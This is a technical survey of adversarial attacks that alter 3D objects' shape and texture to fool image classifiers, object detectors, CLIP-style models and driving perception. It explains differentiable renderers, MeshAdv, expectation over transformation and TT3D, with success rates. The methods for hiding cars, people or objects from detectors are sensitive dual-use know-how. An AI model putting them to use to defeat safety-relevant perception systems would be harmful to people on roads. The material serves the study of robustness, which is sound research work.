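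But most of an object's pixels lie away from its edges. A disc with a radius of 100 pixels covers about 31,400 pixels, and its outline passes through only a few hundred. Changes in shading can therefore affect much more of the picture than changes in the outline, although each outline pixel may change by more. The approach is also fast, with an attack taking a few seconds. It handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an older differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500.

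This gradient can't guide an attack that works by changing the outline, because it doesn't predict changes in the outline, which show up only in the next image. Liu, Tao and colleagues suggest adding visibility in future work, which would make it possible to search for misleading poses as well as misleading surfaces.

### Inventing a slope

Other renderers keep the sharp image but use an approximate gradient at the edges. OpenDR estimates it from the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a vertex receives gradient only from nearby pixels. According to Laine and colleagues, this method also treats highlights as if they moved with the surface, which is wrong for shiny objects.

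*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) replaces the sudden jump in a pixel's brightness with a straight slope. Suppose that moving a vertex two pixels to the right would bring the triangle's edge to the centre of a pixel and brighten that pixel by 0.6. The renderer sets the derivative to 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. It uses this value only if a brighter pixel would reduce the loss, since moving the vertex to the right couldn't make the pixel darker. If the pixel is already inside the triangle, the renderer calculates a slope for movement in each direction and adds the two. It applies no gradient where another surface would hide the edge.

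Xiao and colleagues used this renderer for their attacks. It also calculates shading from the normals, so a vertex's gradient combines the effects of tilting triangles and moving edges.

The weakness of this method is that its gradient is not the true derivative of the rendered image. In the example, the edge is two pixels away and a tiny movement would leave the pixel unchanged, so the correct derivative is zero rather than 0.3. The approximate gradient is useful for fitting a shape that starts far from its target, but it may mislead an attacker who wants to move each vertex by less than a pixel. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) warn in *Soft Rasterizer* that the mismatch can make an optimisation behave unpredictably. Even so, Xiao and colleagues achieved near-perfect success rates under a fixed camera, which shows that an approximate gradient can be good enough for an attack.

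Kato, Beker and colleagues report in *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) that the method's inventors later switched to gradients based on nearby pixels, similar to OpenDR's, to reduce computation.

### Softening the edges

Soft Rasterizer changes the image itself so that it has no sudden jumps. For each triangle j and pixel i, it calculates a value between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the pixel belongs to the triangle:

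D = sigmoid(± d² / σ).

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, with a plus sign inside the triangle and a minus sign outside. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. D is 0.5 on the edge. With the default σ of 0.0001, D is 0.27 for a pixel 0.01 units outside the triangle and 0.02 for one 0.02 units outside. A larger σ gives a wider blur.

The pixel's colour is then a weighted average of the colours of all the triangles and the background. Each triangle's weight is proportional to

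D · exp(z / γ),

where z is larger for triangles nearer the camera, and γ here controls how strongly the nearest triangle dominates. As σ and γ approach zero, the image approaches that of an ordinary renderer.

The gradient is now exact for the rendered image, but the image itself is slightly inaccurate because solid surfaces become slightly transparent near their edges. The user has to choose σ and γ to balance a realistic image against a useful gradient.

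Soft Rasterizer also produces gradients for triangles that other surfaces hide. Liu, Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because it helps when fitting the pose of an object whose hidden parts may come into view. Laine and colleagues argue instead that a surface with no effect on the image should have a gradient of zero. Their view seems to suit an attack with a fixed camera and small movements better, since moving a hidden triangle won't alter a sharp image. Soft edges are also a risk for attackers, because an object optimised on blurred images might depend on colours that show through at the edges, which another renderer won't reproduce.

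Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020) describe the software library PyTorch3D in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*. The library uses a similar blend but includes only the K triangles nearest the camera at each pixel, and the researchers timed it with K set to 10 and 50. Users can also replace the shading and blending steps, and one supplied option gives each pixel the colour of a single triangle, without blending. Two attacks that use PyTorch3D may therefore rely on quite different images and gradients.

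### Blending only the pixels that an edge crosses

Laine and colleagues get their gradients from antialiasing, the standard computer graphics technique for removing jagged edges. Their renderer, nvdiffrast, first produces a sharp image and records which triangle each pixel shows. Where two neighbouring pixels show different triangles, it checks whether an outline passes between their centres. If one does, it blends some of one pixel's colour into the other, depending on where the outline crosses. The share rises steadily from zero, when the outline is halfway between the centres, to 50% when it reaches one of them.

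Suppose the edge of the 0.8 triangle lies seven tenths of the way from the centre of pixel A to the centre of pixel B. The triangle covers 20% of pixel B, so B becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Moving the edge a further tenth of a pixel raises B by 0.06 to 0.38, which matches the true derivative of 0.6 per pixel. The method is exact for long vertical and horizontal edges. On a long diagonal edge, the covered area can be wrong by an eighth of a pixel.

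A more serious error can occur on fine meshes. The renderer detects an outline only if a triangle next to it covers the centre of at least one pixel, and very small triangles often cover none. This could affect attackers, who prefer fine meshes. But in a test by Laine and colleagues, the gradients were good enough to recover a cube's shape and colours from images of only 4 by 4 pixels, in which a triangle covered about half a pixel on average. The method failed at 2 by 2 pixels. The researchers left out runs in which the mesh became too tangled early on to recover, about a quarter of those at 4 by 4 pixels.

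Among newer renderers, *DiffSoup* (2026) handles surfaces with transparent holes, like a leaf painted on a rectangle. The edge of such a hole lies inside a single triangle, so comparing the triangles at neighbouring pixels doesn't reveal it. *DiffSoup* therefore applies the edge calculation to every pair of neighbouring pixels. *Elastic Triangle Splatting* (2026) describes another renderer, DRTK, which calculates gradients at edges without altering the image.

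### Tracing the light

The renderers described so far model only light that travels straight from a lamp to a surface and then to the camera. Physically based renderers also model light that bounces between surfaces. They trace many random light paths through the scene and average the results, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling.

Random samples almost never land exactly on an edge, so differentiating them one by one misses the boundary part of the gradient. *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* (Li, Aittala and colleagues) solves this by also sampling the edges. Its renderer, redner, picks a random point on an outline, measures the brightness on both sides, and multiplies the difference by the speed at which the edge would move. In the earlier example, each edge sample gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If something else hides the edge, both sides have the same brightness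 and the sample correctly contributes nothing.

The same idea works for shadows. An aeroplane's wing may hide part of a lamp from a point on the aeroplane's body. Moving the edge of the wing changes how much of the lamp is hidden. Redner samples that edge too, so it gives the attacker a gradient for darkening one part of an object by moving another. Li and colleagues include adversarial examples among their prototype applications.

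An alternative, called reparameterisation, is to change coordinates so that the edge stays fixed. In the pixel with the triangle on its left, let x run from 0 to 1 across the pixel, with the edge at x = q. To the left of the edge, we write x = qu, where u runs from 0 to 1 whatever the value of q. The left part then contributes 0.8q and, after a similar change, the right part contributes 0.2(1 − q). Differentiating the sum with respect to q gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, without sampling the edge.

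A pixel with one straight edge is easy to handle this way, but real scenes are harder. Mitsuba 2, a physically based renderer, used a few extra rays to estimate how edges moved. Laine and colleagues note that its gradients were correct only when four samples were enough to work out which surface hid which. Zeng, Cai and Zhao classify this early version as biased, meaning its errors don't average out however many samples it takes. They also describe a later version that removes the bias.

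The current version, Mitsuba 3, samples the boundaries directly again. According to its documentation, *Projective sampling integrators*, the method also captures gradients from shadows and reflections. The documentation demonstrates this by adjusting a curve until its shadows match a target. *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry* builds the method on earlier work. Zeng, Cai and Zhao describe that work as starting from a point on an edge and tracing a light path in both directions, towards the lamp and the camera. This avoids searching for outlines at every bounce.

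These gradients can be infinite or undefined. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) reports that Mitsuba 3's standard method occasionally produced such gradients for vertex positions. The paper used a modified version of the method and also limited the largest gradients before each optimization step.

### What each renderer leaves out

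A renderer that omits part of the behaviour of light produces a less realistic image and an incomplete gradient. Without shadows, the gradient doesn't include how moving a wing changes the shadow on the body below. Without interreflection, the light that surfaces reflect onto each other, it doesn't include how tilting a panel brightens its neighbour. A renderer limited to matt surfaces also can't compute how a small dent shifts a highlight across a car door.

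| Renderer | Treatment of moving edges | Shadows and interreflection | Shiny surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Tao and colleagues | Ignored | No | No |
| Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Sharp image, invented slope | No | No |
| Soft Rasterizer | Blurred edges, all triangles | No | Depends on the shading model |
| PyTorch3D | Blurred edges, nearest K triangles | No | Depends on the shading model |
| nvdiffrast | Antialiasing | No | Yes, if the user programs them |
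| redner | Samples on the edges | Yes | Yes, except perfect mirrors |
| Mitsuba 3 | Samples on the edges | Yes | Yes |

The entries for PyTorch3D and nvdiffrast describe their built-in features, since users can add their own shading. Redner also doesn't support point lights, which it replaces with small area lights, and it requires meshes that don't intersect one another.

The more complete renderers are much slower. Li and colleagues report that in 2018 redner took between a second and a minute to compute each gradient, 10 to 20 times as long as producing the image alone. Xiao and colleagues ran up to five rounds of 1,000 steps for each attack. At redner's speeds, 5,000 gradients would take between 83 minutes and three and a half days for one object, one target label and one view. Xiao and colleagues optimised their meshes with the fast approximate renderer instead, and used an older version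 of Mitsuba, which supplied no gradients, only for testing the results.

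## How does an attack optimise an object's shape?

A differentiable renderer gives the attacker the effect of each vertex on the image. The attacker still has to define a goal and stop the surface from breaking up into spikes. Xiao and colleagues combine both requirements in one cost function. Their method, MeshAdv, looks for the altered mesh S′ that minimises

L(S′) = L_adv(S′; g, y′) + λ L_perceptual(S′).

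The adversarial term L_adv falls as the output of the vision model g approaches the one the attacker wants, specified by the label y′. L_perceptual is small when the alteration is smooth, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

### The adversarial term

For a classifier, L_adv is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the attacker's target. Let p_k be the probability of label k, and let y′_k be 1 for the target label and 0 for all others. Then

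L_adv = −Σ [ y′_k log p_k + (1 − y′_k) log(1 − p_k) ],

where the sum runs over all labels. Suppose a classifier gives an aeroplane a probability of 0.95 for "aeroplane" and 0.01 for the target, "bicycle". The loss is about 7.6. If the attack changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.90, the loss falls to about 0.2.

Xiao and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would push the probability of "bicycle" towards zero, so their program must have used the correct sign to get the results they report.

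For the detector YOLOv3, the goal is to make an object disappear, and y′ is the label of the object to hide. The loss is the highest probability that any box in any grid cell gives to that label:

L_adv = max H(z, b, y′, g(I)),

where H is the probability for box b in cell z. Each step therefore works on the most confident box. If three boxes around a chair have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the attack lowers the first until it drops below 0.7, then turns to the second. Once the maximum is below the detector's threshold, no box for the chair remains.

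### The smoothness term

The adversarial term alone would allow any vertex to move anywhere. Xiao and colleagues discourage uneven movement with a Laplacian penalty, which compares each vertex with the vertices connected to it:

L_perceptual = Σ_i Σ_q ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖².

Here Δv_i is the distance and direction that vertex i has moved from its original position, and q runs over its neighbours. If two neighbours both move by 0.01 in the same direction, their term is zero. If only one moves, the term is 0.0001, and if they move in opposite directions, it is 0.0004. The penalty is therefore highest for fine ripples, which would otherwise be the easiest way to create light and dark patterns on a dense mesh.

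The penalty applies to the vertices' movement and not to the surface itself, so it doesn't smooth away existing edges. It also doesn't limit how far vertices move. Shifting the whole aeroplane sideways incurs no penalty, and bending a wing gradually incurs only a small one.

### One attack from start to finish

Xiao and colleagues start with a 3D model from PASCAL3D+, a collection of everyday objects. They resample its surface into smaller, more even triangles, scale its coordinates to between −1 and 1, and give it a single colour. They then choose a random camera position, with any azimuth and an elevation between 0 and 90 degrees. The scene has background light and one lamp, angled less than 60 degrees from the viewing direction. They keep this camera and lighting setup only if both classifiers recognise the unaltered object.

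The attacker then chooses a target label. Each optimisation step renders the mesh, passes the image to the classifier, and calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to the vertex positions. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that uses running averages of earlier gradients, then moves all the vertices. The camera, light and classifier stay fixed.

The program runs five rounds of 1,000 steps each, changing λ between rounds. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a binary search, which normally raises λ after a success and lowers it after a failure. A larger λ requires a smoother alteration. The aim is to find the smoothest mesh that still produces the target label.

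### Success rates on two classifiers

The main test used seven classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. Each class had 72 combinations of camera and lighting. For each combination, the attack tried to make the classifier label the object as each of the other six classes, which makes 3,024 shape attacks per classifier. The two classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, were trained on ImageNet photographs.

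The table shows the success rates for the easiest target label, all targets and the hardest target. The numbers in brackets are the average Laplacian penalty in ten-thousandths.

| Classifier | Easiest target | All targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 100% (0.84) | 100% (1.8) | 100% (3.0) |
| Inception-v3 | 100% (0.48) | 99.8% (1.2) | 98.6% (2.3) |

These strong results for targeted attacks show that a plain object's shading gives an attacker enough control to choose which wrong answer the model gives. The harder targets required rougher changes, with a penalty roughly four to five times as high as for the easiest targets.

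These conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the test used the same renderer, camera, light and classifier as the optimisation, and each mesh had to work in only one image. Success rates were lower when Xiao and colleagues tested their meshes with another renderer and from new viewpoints.

### Where the surface moves

The shading formula helps explain why the attack moves vertices most on sharply curved parts near the camera. If a vertex in the middle of a flat panel rises, the triangles on one side tilt towards the lamp and those on the other side tilt away. One patch of the panel gets lighter and another gets darker, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

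A vertex on a sharp edge belongs to triangles that face in different directions. If an attacker slides such a vertex along the top of a box, towards the front, the brightness of the top stays the same but the front face tilts. This lets the attacker darken one side of the edge without creating a matching light patch beside it. An edge vertex can also be moved in more directions that change the shading.

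A piece of surface at half the distance from the camera covers about four times as many pixels, so the same tilt changes more of the image.

Xiao and colleagues base their finding on heat maps of movement and compare one of them with a map of curvature. They don't report a correlation across all their meshes, so the strength of the pattern is uncertain.

### Hiding other objects from a detector

Xiao and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 by altering one object to hide others. They placed the Stanford Bunny, a standard test model of a rabbit, on a table in a synthetic room that also contained a chair. One change to the rabbit's shape made YOLOv3 miss the table, and another removed every detection in the scene.

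They also inserted a mesh into a real photograph containing a dog and a bicycle, lighting it to match their estimate of the light from the sky. One altered shape hid the dog and another hid the bicycle. Images with unaltered meshes served as controls.

These demonstrations show that a small change to one object can affect how a detector treats the object's surroundings. But each covers a single scene and has no success rate, so they provide little evidence of how often the attack would work. The renderer also leaves out the shadow that a real object in the photograph would cast on the ground.

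### Whether people notice the change

Xiao and colleagues describe the alterations as barely noticeable. Their user study didn't test this, because participants never saw the original object next to the altered one, but it did show that the objects stay recognisable.

To test whether a change in shape is visible, researchers could show people the original and altered meshes and ask which one was altered. If people did no better than chance, the change would be invisible under those conditions. Letting them inspect the meshes closely from several sides would be a stricter test than showing them one image of each for two seconds.

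The Laplacian penalty measures how unevenly the surface moved, so it can penalise a large but gradual bend less than a tiny spike.

The newer *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) has a similar gap. It asked ten people to pick the most plausible result in each of 100 sets of objects altered by five attacks. Participants preferred the paper's own method, which deforms an object by moving the corners of a cage around it. Their choices rank the attacks against each other, but the preferred results could still look wrong beside the original objects.

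### Two earlier approaches to shape

Liu, Tao and colleagues also move vertices, but with a simpler procedure. Minimising their cost function lowers the probability of one set of labels and, if the attacker wishes, raises that of another. Ordinary gradient descent usually finds a misleading shape in fewer than ten steps. In one example, the classifier recognised a banana with 99% confidence before the attack and labelled it a slug with 91% confidence afterwards.

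One of their experiments replaces the smoothness penalty with a limit of 0.002 units on how far each vertex can move along each axis. Under this limit, optimised movements fooled the classifier more often than random ones. This comparison separates the effect of the attack from the classifier's general sensitivity to dents. The limit prevents large bends, which the Laplacian penalty allows, but it doesn't stop neighbouring vertices from moving in opposite directions.

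Their method can also make a classifier give one object different wrong labels from different sides. They added together the losses for two camera views, with "cat" as the target for one and "dog" for the other, and produced a jaguar that the classifier gave the target label from each view.

Xiao and colleagues criticise this work on five points, including that some of the changes are visible and that it attacks only classifiers. They also object that the original and target labels often seem similar, such as two kinds of animal, whereas MeshAdv turns each of its classes into every other. And because Liu, Tao and colleagues wrote their own renderer, it is hard to tell whether the weakness lies in the object or in that renderer's images. The same doubt applies to MeshAdv's white-box results, which come from a single simplified, though widely available, renderer.

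Zeng and colleagues come closest to a shape attack when they change a normal map, an image that stores two angles at each pixel to describe which way the surface faces. At 448 by 448 pixels, the map gives the attacker up to about 400,000 values to adjust. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient, runs for at most 120 steps and limits the change in each pixel's colour to 18 of 255 levels. Some of their experiments rotate or shift whole objects, but none deforms the mesh.

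On a real surface, neighbouring directions have to fit together, because walking around any closed path must lead back to the starting height. If a and b are the surface's slopes across and down the image, smooth surfaces satisfy

∂a/∂y = ∂b/∂x.

The attack doesn't enforce this condition, so a surface with the altered directions may not exist. The attack resembles a pixel attack in which the lighting and material limit the available colours.

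That freedom helps explain the attack's high success rate, which reached 89.27% on the classifier AlexNet. Zeng and colleagues also attacked a system that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Changing the normals made it answer wrongly in 83.67% of cases, compared with 96.33% for changing pixels.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Liu, Tao and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
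| What changes | Surface directions in one image | Vertex positions | Vertex positions |
| Limit on the change | Colour of each pixel | Movement of each vertex, in one test | Penalty on uneven movement |
| Goal | Any wrong answer | Any or a chosen wrong answer | A chosen wrong label, or a missed object |
| Typical or maximum effort | Up to 120 steps | Usually under 10 steps | Five rounds of 1,000 steps |

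The success rates of the three attacks are not directly comparable, because the goals, limits and classifiers all differ.

### Flat outlines

Most of MeshAdv's effect comes through shading, but shape also determines an object's outline. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, isolate the outline by optimising flat shapes of a single colour. They describe the edge of a shape as

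F(t) = Σ c_k e^{ikt}, with k from −K to K,

where t runs from 0 to 2π as a point travels once around the edge. The real and imaginary parts of F(t) are the point's horizontal and vertical positions. The coefficient c₀ sets the shape's centre, c₁ and c₋₁ make an ellipse, and the rest add finer detail. With K = 25, only 51 complex numbers define the whole outline.

To turn the outline into pixels, the method calculates how many times the outline winds around each pixel. For a simple outline, this winding number is 1 inside and 0 outside. Because the exact number jumps at the edge, it has no useful gradient. The method therefore approximates it with a sum over sampled points on the outline. This sum changes gradually near the edge, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. Further penalties keep the fine details small compared with the basic ellipse.

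Wang and colleagues optimised pale shapes on a black background for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. When the shapes used more than 20 Fourier terms, most of the seven networks they tested gave the intended label over 96% of the time. One network's confidence in the label "polar bear" rose from 1.14% to 98.86% when the number of terms, K, increased from 5 to 25.

Not all of these shapes are adversarial examples in the usual sense. The one for "tench", a kind of fish, looks like a fish to people too, so the classifier is not clearly wrong. The experiment is better evidence that these networks get a lot of information from outlines than that they are easy to deceive.

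An attack on YOLOv3 gives clearer evidence of deception. It placed a solid white shape over a person, spanning at most 60% of the height and width of the person's bounding box. In an example image, the optimised shape cut the detector's confidence to 15.9%. Rectangles, ellipses, triangles and stars of similar area left confidence between 93.2% and 94.9%, so covering part of the person was not enough to cause the drop. On 140 photographs, more detailed outlines worked better, and the attack also reduced the precision of two other detectors.

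The white shape is still a flat, plainly visible patch. Unlike most patches, it has no pattern inside, so its interior has zero entropy and would not trigger a defence that looks for dense detail. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the method to a 3D mesh with a spherical version of the Fourier series, but they have not done so.

### Wrinkles in an image

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, use imitation wrinkles to attack vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. The wrinkles look three-dimensional, but the attack makes them by deforming a finished image, without a mesh, camera or light source.

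The program adds together ripples of three sizes around random centres to make an imaginary height z at each point of the picture. It then shifts each pixel's sampling position in proportion to the slope of z, which stretches some areas and squeezes others. Finally, it multiplies the brightness by

b + β ẑ,

where ẑ is the height rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A real wrinkle is light or dark depending on which way its sides face the lamp. In this formula, high points are always brighter, wherever the light comes from. The distortion also spreads across the entire picture, including the background, so it can't represent a change to one object.

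The attack needs no gradients. A genetic algorithm keeps the wrinkle settings that work best, combines and varies them, and tests the new settings, with up to 350 trials per image. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of four models from the CLIP family by 32 to 54 percentage points. OpenAI's version fell from 93% to 42%.

Some of that loss may come from darkening. The permitted settings for b and β include 0.4 and 0.2, which would leave every part of the image at 40% to 60% of its original brightness. The changes are also visible. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how natural the pictures looked, and the originals scored 3.65, while the most effective attacks scored between 2.29 and 2.72.

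### Recent attacks on 3D shapes

Several recent shape attacks target lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and so depends much more on geometry than on colour. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) optimises meshes that a lidar system detects from one direction but not another. One design has an open channel that the laser pulses pass through, so a scanner behind it records almost nothing. *OBJVanish* (2025) adjusts the text prompts for a program that generates 3D objects to find shapes that lidar detectors miss.

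Point-cloud attacks also try to keep the surface plausible. Nampoothiry and colleagues penalise both the distance between the original and altered points and changes in the surface's direction. None of these attacks targets camera images.

*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests mesh-shape attacks on driving systems that combine images from six cameras into a map of the surrounding vehicles. The attacker places an object beside a car so that the system misses the car, puts it in the wrong place or detects vehicles that aren't there. As in the example with the rabbit and the table, the attacker alters a different object from the one they want to hide.

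The object starts as a grey cylinder 2 metres high with a radius of 30 centimetres. Its mesh has 1,642 vertices, each of which can move up to 10 centimetres. The researchers render it with PyTorch3D and optimise a single object over 28,130 moments from recorded drives, so it has to work in many scenes and from many directions.

A detector called BEVDet had a mean average precision of 30.9% without the object and 26.3% with the plain cylinder, which blocks part of the view. Optimising the cylinder's shape alone lowered the precision only to 25.2%, while optimising its colours alone lowered it to 13.6%. Optimising both lowered it to 13.0%.

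The shape therefore contributed very little, even though vertices could move by a third of the cylinder's radius. MeshAdv could still achieve near-perfect results because each of its meshes had to mislead a classifier in only one known image. The shading on a dent changes with the camera and the light, so a dent that helps the attack in one scene may not help in another. When Li, Xiang and colleagues built a physical version of their object, they left its shape unchanged and optimised only its colours.

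## How is texture optimised, and is it a stronger route than shape?

From a single known viewpoint, a texture attack works about as well as a shape attack. Xiao and colleagues repeated their targeted test with one adjustable colour per triangle, and 99.8% of the attacks succeeded on DenseNet and 100% on Inception-v3. The typical colour change was about 0.01, or roughly three levels out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

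Texture has an advantage over shape when the object turns, because a painted mark keeps its contrast with the surrounding paint, while the shading on a dent changes with the angle of the light. But the mark still appears larger, smaller or slanted as the camera moves, so the attacker has to find a pattern that works under all these changes.

### Averaging over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) for this purpose. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the target label in one image. EOT raises its average log-probability over many random images of the object, by maximising

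E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], averaged over t drawn from T.

Here x is the original texture, x′ is the altered one and y′ is the target label. T is a range of conditions that the attacker chooses, such as camera positions and lighting. Each t turns a texture into an image of the object under one random set of these conditions. The second term limits how different the altered object looks. It compares images rather than textures because viewers see the image.

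For example, one change to a texture might raise the log-probability of the target label by 2 from one viewpoint and lower it by 1 from each of four others. An attack optimised only for the first viewpoint would make this change. But it lowers the average over the five viewpoints by 0.4, so under EOT a change that gains only 0.3 from every viewpoint would be better.

The logarithm also gives more weight to views where the attack is failing. If the target label has a probability of 0.9 in nine views and 0.001 in a tenth, the tenth view accounts for about 88% of the loss.

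EOT needs a gradient for every view. For a fixed camera and lighting, Athalye and colleagues write the image as Mx + b, where M lists how much each point of the texture contributes to each pixel, and b is the background. Multiplying the pixel gradient by the transpose of M gives the texture gradient, because it passes each pixel's gradient back to the texture points visible in it. Every new pose needs a new M. To save time, they required new poses in only eight of the 40 images they averaged over at each step. Because the poses keep changing, the texture can't depend on how its points line up with the pixels in one image.

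The experiment covered ten objects, including a turtle, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target labels for each. In new random poses, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of images on average and the correct label in only 1.1%. It classified the original objects correctly in 68.8% of images. Some textures did much worse than the average. EOT maximises an average, so it can't guarantee success from every viewpoint or on every object.

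An attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a more visible change. The 3D textures in this test altered the image about 100 times as much as the flat adversarial pictures in the same paper, although the two tests used different objects and transformations.

Different conditions can also require conflicting changes to the texture. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) attacked a robot with a wrist-mounted camera that started between 25 and 80 centimetres from the altered object. From far away the camera captures only coarse patterns, while close up it also captures fine detail. The optimisation therefore began with distant views to set the coarse pattern, then moved gradually to closer views to add detail.

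### What the attacker adjusts

The simplest texture is a separate colour for each triangle or vertex. With a colour for each vertex, a mesh of 10,000 vertices gives the attacker 30,000 numbers to adjust, three per vertex. The pattern can't be finer than the spacing of the mesh's vertices.

A UV map, the flat image wrapped around an object, avoids this limit because its resolution doesn't depend on the mesh. A map of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million adjustable values. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) reports that textures optimised this way have difficulty converging, and instead generates the map with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image. Some vehicle attacks use fewer values by repeating one small pattern over the whole surface.

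Many attackers also penalise differences between neighbouring colours. Xiao and colleagues apply this penalty to neighbouring pixels in the rendered image, so it has no effect on parts of the object that the camera can't see.

Attackers can also target a scene stored as Gaussian splats, which are many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, to reproduce effects such as reflections. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this in *ComplicitSplat* to make a car look like grass from above and normal from the ground. They edited about 25 views with an image generator, then adjusted the splats to match. Without access to the six detectors they tested, they hid cars or stop signs in 40% to 65% of views, depending on the disguise. The related *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) instead uses a detector's gradients to alter the splats directly.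 The disguise in *ComplicitSplat* threatens systems that render downloaded scenes, and the paper doesn't test it on physical objects. Ordinary paint couldn't reproduce the disguise, because paint looks much the same from every direction.

### Colouring an object through a neural network

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, by Huang, Dong and colleagues, presents TT3D, a method that adjusts colours indirectly. It first fits a neural radiance field (NeRF) to photographs of an object taken from several sides. A NeRF estimates the colour and density at any point in space, so it can reproduce the photographs and generate new views.

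The type of NeRF in TT3D stores lists of numbers, known as features, in a 3D grid. To find the colour at a point x, it looks up the features f(x) and passes them to a small neural network M, so that

colour(x) = M(f(x)).

A second grid and network handle density. The marching cubes algorithm then converts density into a mesh. It divides space into small cubes, checks which corners of each cube lie inside the object, and places triangles between the inside and outside corners.

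The attack changes the features in the colour grid and the weights of the colour network together, and the vertices take their new colours from the result. The attack also moves the vertices directly, without changing how the triangles connect. Huang and colleagues avoided adjusting the density grid because doing so badly deformed the objects, and checking the deformation would have meant running marching cubes repeatedly.

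At each step, TT3D renders the mesh with nvdiffrast from random viewpoints and minimises

E[ L(I, y′) ] + β (λ₁R_rgb + λ₂R_cd + λ₃R_lap + λ₄R_edge).

L is the classifier's loss for the target label in image I. R_rgb is the squared difference between images of the altered and original objects. The other three terms control the shape:

- R_cd, the Chamfer distance, keeps the vertices near the original surface by measuring the distance from each vertex to the nearest one on the other mesh.
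- R_lap smooths the surface to stop it from folding through itself. The similar penalty in MeshAdv smooths the vertices' movement instead.
- R_edge controls the length of the triangles' edges, which also keeps the surface smooth.

The method applies EOT to the object's pose and distance as well as to the contrast and blur of the finished image.

### Success on other classifiers

Huang and colleagues attacked 100 objects and rendered each one from 100 random viewpoints. They compared TT3D with a version of MeshAdv that changes vertex colours and positions directly. The table shows targeted success rates when the attack used only one of the eleven classifiers, ResNet-101.

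| What the attack adjusts | ResNet-101 | Range on ten others | Average on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex colours and positions directly | 99.9% | 0.8–8.7% | 3.3% |
| Colour network | 56.9% | 22.9–56.2% | 33.0% |
| Colour grid | 80.9% | 37.3–80.6% | 52.9% |
| Grid and network (TT3D) | 89.0% | 51.5–89.1% | 65.4% |

The direct attack worked from almost every viewpoint on ResNet-101 but nearly always failed on other classifiers, so robustness to viewpoint doesn't imply transfer between models. The results were similar when the attack used DenseNet-121. The direct attack succeeded on 99.1% of images for that model and an average of 2.2% for the others, compared with 96.7% and 51.1% for TT3D.

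TT3D's objects also misled models built for other tasks. A detector that searches for any object named in text wrongly detected the target object in 76.9% of images. The target appeared in 32.3% of a captioning model's captions. Both tests used plain white backgrounds, which make the task simpler than it would be in a normal scene. The method had some success in other renderers and with printed objects.

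Some of the gap between TT3D and direct optimisation could come from how each attack treats colour changes. TT3D penalises visible changes, whereas Huang and colleagues placed no limit on colour changes in the direct attack, to show its limitations more clearly. Running the direct attack with TT3D's colour penalty, or with a smoothness penalty on its colours, would help separate the effect of the penalty from that of the optimisation method.

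### Why linked colours overfit less

An attack overfits when it relies on peculiarities of the classifier used to make it. Optimising thousands of independent colours makes this easy, because each colour can follow its own gradient and the result can be a fine, noisy pattern that does not fool other networks.

For example, the gradient might favour changes of +3, −2, +2 and −1 at four neighbouring points. If the four colours are independent, the attack creates an alternating pattern. If one parameter controls all four equally, the changes add up to +2, so all four points become slightly brighter, with no alternating pattern. In TT3D, neighbouring points share grid features and every point uses the same colour network, which favours broad patterns over isolated specks.

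Huang and colleagues blame overfitting on the large number of values in a mesh, but the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, because a feature grid can hold millions of numbers, more than many meshes use for their colours. The small colour network alone also transferred less well than the grid and network together, partly because it often failed to mislead even ResNet-101. How the parameters link the colours probably matters more than their number.

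Broad patterns can survive heavy smoothing. In *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) coloured a submarine so that classifiers would label it a whale. The texture still worked reasonably well after much of its fine detail was blurred away, although they show this in only a few examples.

Their main method improves transfer differently, by averaging the loss over six classifiers as well as using several views. Four of the six had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and attacks on such models tend to produce patterns that people can recognise. The researchers coloured a 3D tank for six target labels and tested it on 18 classifiers. Average accuracy fell from 73.4% to between 0.1% and 8.7%, depending on the target. A breakdown by background gives a higher average of about 13%, so the exact size of the drop is unclear.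 These figures measure how often the classifiers still recognised the tank, and a wrong answer was not necessarily the target label.

Covering an object with a picture of the target is much less effective than optimising its texture. When Pestana and colleagues wrapped a photograph of a banana around the tank, a classifier labelled it a banana in only one of their four sample images. Random colours are also weak. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a robot failed 15.6% of tasks without an attack, 24.6% with random noise and 95.8% with their optimised texture.

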